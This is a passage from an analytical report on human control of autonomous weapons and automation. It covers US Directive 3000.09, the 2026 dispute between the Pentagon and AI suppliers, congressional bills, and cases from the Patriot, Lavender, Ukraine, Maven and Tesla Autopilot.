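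The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects two common mistakes about the policy. Contrary to many news reports, the policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and "human judgment" does not mean manual control of the weapon. Even so, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (summer 2026), an unnamed Pentagon official assured the public that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited Directive 3000.09, which contains no such requirement. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but the armed forces could abandon that practice without changing the directive.

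### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

The stricter part of the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

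At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the developers have a plan for testing. At the second review, they need test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon. The tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

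This is close to an evidence gate, but it does not set a number that a weapon must meet. British regulators set a maximum accident rate for automatic landing. The directive calls only for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work and for failures reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not contain any. A fixed number would mean less in war than in automatic landing, because an enemy can change its behaviour to defeat a weapon. But without one, reviewers can decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results.

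The directive is stronger on changes to an approved weapon. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Such a rule would have required a new review of Boeing's expansion of MCAS on the 737 MAX. But it works only if someone decides that a change is substantial and asks for the review.

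Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the panel's senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and drones and not at people. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The change was modest, but it allows a supervised autonomous gun to guard an uncrewed autonomous boat without senior review. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt too. All these weapons must still pass the ordinary tests.

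The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the panel's approvals and the points the panel must verify. Testing and legal review are still required, but senior officials outside the programme no longer have to look at the results. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the missed review to take place later.

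Congress has not limited the use of waivers under the directive, but a provision of the defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any it issues. Two earlier laws, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, require the secretary to report any change to the directive to the defence committees within 30 days and give the reasons. They also require an annual report to the committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many the panel has approved or turned down.

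### The limits that AI companies set

For a time, some of the firmest limits on military AI came from the companies that made it. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. In February 2025 it removed that pledge from its published principles, along with one against surveillance that violated international norms, and promised human oversight in general terms instead. Its executives said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Because the pledge was voluntary, Google could drop it without showing that AI had become reliable enough for weapons, and its executives did not argue that it had.

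In January 2026 the Pentagon turned against AI suppliers' limits on the use of their models. On 9 January Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). He also released a memorandum that month calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. The new contract terms removed companies' ability to forbid, through their own usage policies, things that the law and the department's policies allowed. They did not change what the department's directive on autonomous weapons allowed.

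Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's terms. Its model Claude was already in use on the department's classified networks, and the company did not object to most military uses, but it wanted to keep two exclusions, for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

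Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that law and policy already dealt with the dangers. They objected to a private company deciding what the military could do with a tool it had bought, and they did not want to learn in the middle of an operation that a supplier disapproved of it. When Anthropic held out, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Liang calls the measures unprecedented. Anthropic challenged them in court.

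Each side had a valid point. Elected governments, not software companies, are accountable for wars, so it would be strange for a supplier's terms of use to decide how a country fights. But Anthropic's claim about weapons concerned reliability, and the Pentagon responded by asking the company to rely on existing policy rather than by providing test results. That policy does not require a human in the loop, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic offered a judgment about its own models but published no measurements of how they performed in weapons.

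OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses of its models but obtained a clause against using them to direct autonomous weapons on their own wherever law or department policy requires human control. The clause's effect depends on those rules, and it may forbid much less than it appears to, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every autonomous weapon. OpenAI also said that the contract held the Pentagon to the rules as they then stood, which would protect against a later rewrite.

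### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and warns that competitors are developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It cites no test results or combat records to show that autonomous weapons now need less supervision.

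Trump's memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and it leaves commanders accountable for how they use it. It does not order the department to weaken human judgment, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which describes a human on the loop at most. It repeatedly refers to the chain of command but never uses the directive's phrase about human judgment. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military AI, so the new weapons policy was due a month before the methods that might have informed it.

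Other clauses deal with the dispute over suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz say the second requirement is widely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency may make exceptions, but its head must report each one to the White House within 30 days. These exceptions can last up to a year, whereas the waiver for autonomous weapons has no expiry date.

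The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department issued the new directive by then or in the next three months. If it did, the law required Hegseth to explain the changes to the defence committees within 30 days.

Specialists disagreed that summer about how much needed to change. Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 text, told NOTUS that he had written it to adapt to new technology and was not very worried about an update, because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, feared that the department would move too fast and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions without rewriting them from scratch.

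*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposed a larger change, which was for the department to treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive covers only weapons, and much of the AI in recent wars, including the software that US forces used to pick out targets in Iran, advises people and does not fire anything. The proposal would close a gap in the present definitions, under which a program that sends an officer a thousand suggested targets may face no senior review, while a drone that chooses between two boats can face two.

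Meanwhile the department was preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the decision to a purchasing system that could not keep up with technological change. A memorandum of 30 November directs the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning to make the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. Its organisers noted that if Congress does not pass the laws the command needs, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

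The number of weapons deployed affects human control even if the directive does not change. One operator can watch a single autonomous boat closely but cannot do the same for 50. A large force of cheap drones could therefore reduce supervision in practice while every drone still met the definition of an operator-supervised weapon.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

The dispute with Anthropic also prompted Congress to consider requiring human judgment by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the draft as the committee's first attempt to regulate the subject. Most of the text on the subject came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also included much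 of a bill by Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, who used the phrase "ultimate human responsibility".

The committee's text would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Liang, it would also specify what a system needs for people to exercise that judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, and switch to manual control. The system would have to record how it selected its targets and give operators enough data to monitor it. A separate provision would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

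The proposed text would go further than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise once they are active, though it still would not put a human in the loop. It would also conflict with one of the main military reasons for building these weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that they might operate where an enemy has cut or jammed communications, but an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot stop it. If Congress passed the text and the Pentagon read it strictly, weapons designed to work without a communications link could be illegal. Under a looser reading, a timer or a boundary set before launch might count as a method of stopping the weapon, and the law would then require roughly what the directive already does.

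The Coons and Reed bill tried to tie human judgment to risk. The version posted by the U.S. Senate (2026) sorts weapons into two levels, one for those whose malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life and one for those whose malfunction would pose moderate to high risk. This is clearer than "appropriate", although the moderate-to-high level would cover very different weapons. NOTUS found that the committee's draft still did not explain what human judgment would involve in practice.

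Some of the draft's less noticed provisions could matter more. One would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, giving reviewers the kind of evidence that aviation regulators already have. Another, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. Airline pilots lost practice for decades before regulators responded, so measuring this early would be useful. The draft would also give the Pentagon's independent testing office the job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

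The House version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues as the Senate version, but gives fewer specific instructions. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before in protest at the war with Iran, although their own party had largely written its rules on autonomous weapons. On 4 December congressional leaders were about to release a compromise text, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nobody outside the negotiations yet knew whether it included the Senate's rules.

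### Speed, rivals and missing test results

The decisions that set up safeguards paid the most attention to performance. The 2012 directive grew out of concern that weapons would fail, and both versions made approval depend on tests. The decisions to loosen limits in 2025 and 2026 had other stated reasons. Google cited competition between countries, the White House cited competitors and bureaucratic delay, and Hegseth's new command is a response to slow purchasing and expensive weapons. None of these public decisions relied on test results that support greater autonomy, though such results may exist in classified files.

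The government does have a safety argument for autonomy. In a March 2018 paper, it held that automatic identification and tracking can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less danger to civilians. That is plausible for some weapons, just as automatic landing proved safer than human pilots in fog. But the argument is about what autonomous weapons could do, and each weapon has to be tested to find out whether it does.

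Speed and rivalry are also serious reasons not to require human approval. If an enemy's weapons react in seconds, a force that waits for approval may lose. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months and that lawmakers had to consider adversaries' plans. This argument supports building and testing autonomous weapons quickly, but it is not evidence that a given weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian.

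Habituation explains little of this history. Senior people at the Pentagon, Google and the White House made these decisions openly, under pressure from competitors, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy was not the gradual result of years of uneventful use. Habituation is more likely to matter lower in the chain of command, where an officer has to judge the hundredth target that a program has suggested that day.

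## Human approval of strikes in Iraq, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armies have used automated targeting in combat for decades, usually with a person who could approve or stop an attack. How much control that person really had has varied greatly. Some operators had learned not to question a system that usually seemed right. Others had only seconds to decide, or had lost contact with the weapon or with people who could have identified the target. These problems need different remedies, and the mix of problems differed among the wars in Iraq, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

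### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar mainly by how it flies, using categories such as aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). In semi-automatic mode, a battery cannot fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

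When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains that engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system meant to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, in crowded air where its software was much more likely to misidentify objects.

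During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception. According to official figures, Patriots destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) points out that a report for a House committee put the share below 9%. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew had shot one down. The Army kept using automatic mode after the war and later reduced its crews' training and experience.

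Sociologists call this pattern normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to see breaking its own safety rule as normal because nothing bad has happened. The Army had some evidence for automatic mode, but it was disputed and covered only hits on Scuds, not how often the software would misidentify friendly aircraft as missiles.

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have answered an electronic query used to recognise friendly aircraft, had failed. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also working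 alone because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

A person made the decision to fire, and Bode and Watts cite an account describing the officer as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry gave about a minute. Even a minute might not have been enough, since the crew had nobody to consult and the Army had trained it to fire early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its rules for self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

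Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone had taken a second look and made a launcher ready. On 2 April this safeguard failed. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the system. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The order unintentionally authorised an attack, because the batteries below were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

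The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriots had stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. It criticised the system's "largely automatic" operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war. Those nine missiles flew among about 41,000 allied flights. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even one error per million observations would have produced several false targets. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system that should have caught them had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

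Crews were under time pressure, but that does not explain why they believed the software so readily. Habituation during long, quiet shifts may explain some of it. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the crews' trust came at least as much from their instructors and commanders. The Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

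*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the shootdowns to how the armed forces buy and develop software. Some evidence supports this. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot misclassified objects. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, and the Army did not cover the known weakness in crews' training. Lost communications mattered mainly in the Tornado shootdown, where a good link to other radars might have shown the battery that the "missile" was a returning jet.

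After the F-18's loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually leave too little time to ask permission, so this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army tested a better-informed command post and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Yet in an operational test around 2006, Hawley's team still saw many of the errors that had led to the shootdowns, and by 2017 he found that training was not substantially longer. By then he had concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

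### Bode's argument about air defence

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, sees the Patriot as part of a wider shift. She and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down airliners or friendly jets. They argue that as designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Operators had little to do until they had to do something very hard within seconds. Armed forces came to treat this as an acceptable amount of human control by working that way, without ever stating it as a rule.

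They had done so for decades before governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) set out the theory, and *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extended it to loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, and to software that recommends targets. If Bode is right, diplomats negotiating a requirement for "meaningful human control" may find that armies have already given the term a weak meaning.

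The Patriot's history up to 2003 fits this argument well. Its operators gradually went from controlling the system to supervising it as the Army added functions to meet new threats. US rules required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience officials were satisfied if someone was sitting at the console. The Pentagon later accepted part of this practice in Directive 3000.09, which exempted many supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

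The change was debated, but only inside the service, without the public. The Army had originally rejected automatic mode, and Hawley argued against it again in 1992 and lost. Control also tightened in at least one case. The Air Force's restrictions after the F-18 incident were still in force in 2017, which suggests that a failure can raise the accepted standard, at least when it kills people on the army's own side. Bode and Watts chose systems that had been involved in disasters, so their cases show how supervision fails, but not how often.

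### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli targeting program called Lavender. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that in the first weeks it flagged up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

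At first, officers used the scores as one aid among others. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, staff checked several hundred of the flagged people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he added nothing except a "stamp of approval". He recalled handling dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

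If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. These figures are only illustrations, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and the error rate could have changed as commanders adjusted the score needed to flag someone.

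The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and military rules. This conflicts with the officers' account of what the software did. But the two accounts of the time spent checking could both be accurate, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. Records of individual approvals would be much better evidence than either account.

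The officers also described constant pressure from above for more targets. Unlike the Patriot crews, they were working at a pace their commanders chose, since a suspect asleep at home does not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. Habituation is likely in someone who approves dozens of names a day, but the checks were also brief because commanders had told officers that they need not look further. Lost communications do not seem to have played any part.

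Unlike the US Army before 2003, Israeli commanders apparently measured how often their system was wrong before they relaxed the checks. But the measurement covered only whether the people sampled belonged to Hamas, not whether a strike on someone's home would be lawful or who else would be inside. It is unclear whether anyone had decided in advance what error rate would be too high. Without such a limit, a check like this can end up only recording an error rate that commanders are willing to accept.

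### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, lost communications have done the most to reduce the operator's role. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. Jamming often cuts that link near the front, especially in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and a computer aboard the drone tracks it in the camera image and steers into it without further commands.

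In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads a US association for AI, points out that approval of every attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention for each decision. The war has undermined all three, and he calls the requirement "effectively dead". That goes too far for drones with terminal guidance, because the pilot still chooses the particular target, much as with a homing missile. US policy would probably class such a drone as semi-autonomous. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack in the last few hundred metres if a civilian car appears or a soldier tries to surrender. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, most systems in Ukraine still have an operator in or on the loop, and full autonomy is rare.

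Some evidence suggests that terminal guidance works. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, hitting a target would take one or two drones instead of five to ten. The estimates do not come from a controlled trial, and they measure whether a drone reached the chosen target, not whether the pilot chose the right one. Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, but that figure includes drones that pilots steered all the way.

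Drones can be protected from jamming without being made more autonomous. Some unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which the enemy cannot jam, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable adds weight and limits how far the drone can fly.

Ukraine is also short of people. One brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and frontline units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants to let operators work from anywhere in the country and eventually to make drones fully autonomous. Working remotely would protect operators without removing them from decisions, but it depends on the communications that Russia is trying to cut.

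Further from the front, time and attention are the greater problem. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still check the targets and decide what to attack, and Ukrainian officials say the software filters information for them rather than replacing their judgment. The Cipher Brief's commentary warns that tired analysts may approve whatever the software recommends. The worry is reasonable, but the commentary gives no figures on how often analysts reject a target, so it does not establish that this is happening in Ukraine.

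### Defence against mass drone attack

The case for removing human approval is strongest in air defence. Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys into Ukraine in one night in September 2025, according to the Ukrainian air force. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy such drones without a person approving each interception, though people set the rules beforehand and supervise. The Cipher Brief's commentary argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could kill more soldiers and civilians than letting the interceptors act within a fraction of a second.

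Hawley criticises the Patriot but agrees that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each shot. People can also disregard correct information from their instruments, as the crew of the US warship Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Human approval would be a poor safeguard if it only slowed the defence or introduced mistakes like this.

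The risk of a mistaken strike depends partly on where the system operates. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as an Army Ranger who once authorised fire that wounded two of his men. He opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. The Patriot shootdowns show that systems can also misidentify aircraft when the sky is full of friendly jets. Interceptors over Ukraine have an easier task when they chase slow attack drones in airspace closed to airliners, and mistakenly hitting a friendly drone kills no crew. That advantage would shrink if crewed aircraft flew nearby.

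Autonomy probably saves lives in this setting, although the argument is based more on the speed of the attack than on measurements. The Cipher Brief's commentary gives no interception rate for Octopus and no count of its mistakes. Both are needed to judge whether a defence that works against slow drones is ready for busier airspace.

Carey proposes moving the human decision earlier instead of giving it up. Commanders would divide the battlefield into areas, rate the risk in each, and load limits on autonomy into the drone before launch. The drone might be free to attack in an empty field for one hour but need approval near a hospital. When the hour ran out, or the drone crossed a boundary, it would switch to its most restrictive setting. This would work without a radio link and give commanders time to think about the decision, but its safety would depend on the accuracy of the information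 on the map.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

Faulty information appears to have been the problem in Iran. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven and is made by the US company Palantir. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that Maven combines data from many sources on one screen. Its tools can identify and track objects, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians and assess the damage afterwards. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude.

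A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to decide on each one, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war. RUSI's researchers describe the pace as unprecedented for US precision strikes and say it is unclear how much people oversaw the AI tools. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision.

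One US strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). RUSI's researchers put the civilian death toll at nearly 200. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its investigators' findings by 26 November. The RUSI commentary also attributes the strike to faulty historical data, which it treats as a human error probably made worse by cuts to the military's work on preventing civilian harm.

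*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may be correct in a narrow sense. If an old record listed the building as a military target, software that displayed the record faithfully was working as designed. But human approval is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, and the person approving can catch it only if the screen makes clear how old the information is and there is time to look for something newer. It is still not publicly known whether Maven made the age of the information clear or whether the pace of the campaign left time to check. Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

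Blaming human error can also hide its causes. After the F-18 was lost in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the missile. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The people who approved the Minab target may likewise have followed a process that gave them little chance to notice the error.

Nothing suggests that lost communications contributed to the strike on the school. Time pressure may have, though it would have come from the number of targets the United States chose to hit on the first day. The United States had a military reason to hurry, since Iran could hide or use its weapons once the war had begun, but that applies much more to missile launchers than to a building that has stood in the same place for years. The officials' complaint about over-reliance on AI suggests habituation or automation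 complacency, the poor monitoring that comes from expecting a system to work. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is hard to say whether reviewers trusted the software too much or had too many targets to review.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. ARI, a US advocacy group, had proposed in April that Congress guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. That minimum is very short compared with the minute that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had, or the roughly 20 seconds that the Israeli officer recalled spending on each target.

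A minimum review time also doesn't help a reviewer who has the wrong information. In an interview for the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode argued that people must work out, while designing and testing a system, how its users will be able to understand and question its output. The Cipher Brief's commentary suggests checking whether users do so in practice by auditing how often reviewers overrule the software, and treating near-total agreement under a heavy workload as a warning. For Maven, the Pentagon could publish how many proposed targets its officers rejected on the first day of the war, and how long they spent on the ones they approved.

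## Tesla and the driver who must supervise

Tesla sells cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves but require a driver to supervise. Autopilot, released in October 2015, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla began testing with customers in 2020, also handles junctions, traffic lights and turns. Both are Level 2 systems, or partial automation, which means that the car controls steering and speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. According to CBT News, Tesla has described Autopilot as intended for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over.

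That promise has changed little in eleven years, but Tesla has changed how it enforces the promise many times. Until 2023 it mostly made the checks stricter, usually after deaths or under pressure from regulators. Since 2024 it has let FSD drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has told them they can sometimes text.

### How a car checks its driver

For years Tesla relied on a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel, to detect the driver's hands. A hand resting still produces almost no force, so the car may warn a driver who is already holding the wheel. A weight strapped to the rim can register as a hand. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered the seller of one such weight to stop marketing it. The sensor also cannot detect where the driver is looking.

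A cabin camera can supply that information. Software estimates the position of the driver's head and eyes and warns a driver who looks away for too long, although darkness, sunglasses or a covered lens can interfere. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, note that no car on sale can detect what its driver is thinking. The airline pilots whose minds wandered in NASA's simulator might well have done so without triggering a camera's warning.

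| Date | Change at Tesla | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot arrives; drivers can go minutes without touching the wheel | Starting point |
| September 2016 | Drivers who ignore three audible warnings in an hour lose Autopilot until they park | Stricter |
| June 2018 | Warnings come after about 30 seconds at motorway speed | Stricter |
| May 2021 | The cabin camera starts to check attention in some cars | Stricter |
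| December 2023 | A recall adds larger warnings and week-long suspensions | Stricter |
| Mid-2024 | FSD stops asking for hands on the wheel while the camera can see the driver's eyes | Looser for hands |
| December 2025 | Musk says that FSD allows texting in some traffic | Looser for eyes |
| January 2026 | Some robotaxis in Austin carry passengers with no monitor on board | No supervisor in the car |

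### The Florida crash and a disputed safety figure

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to see the truck and react.

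The board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for inattention, which it attributed to his relying too heavily on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. It judged steering torque a poor measure of attention and in 2017 asked Tesla and five other carmakers to develop a better one. All except Tesla had replied by February 2020.

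NHTSA took a more favourable view. In January 2017 it closed its own investigation of the crash without finding a defect, and reported that the rate of crashes serious enough to deploy an airbag had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued for the data and reported in 2019 that only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records from before and after installation, and that in those cars the crash rate had risen by 59%. This doesn't prove that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars may have been unusual and the data did not show whether the system was on. But it left very little support for the 40% figure, which had been the main official evidence for Autopilot's safety in those years.

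Tesla could still have monitored drivers better. In May 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla engineers had discussed eye tracking and executives had turned it down. Musk replied that Tesla had rejected it because it was ineffective, not because of its cost. Three years later Tesla began using the cabin camera to check whether drivers were paying attention.

### What drivers do after a month

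The best direct evidence of habituation in cars comes from trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports the first of these trials, in which ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but is meant to be used with hands on the wheel. As the drivers got used to the system, they became more likely to handle a phone or the car's electronics, and to take both hands off the wheel.

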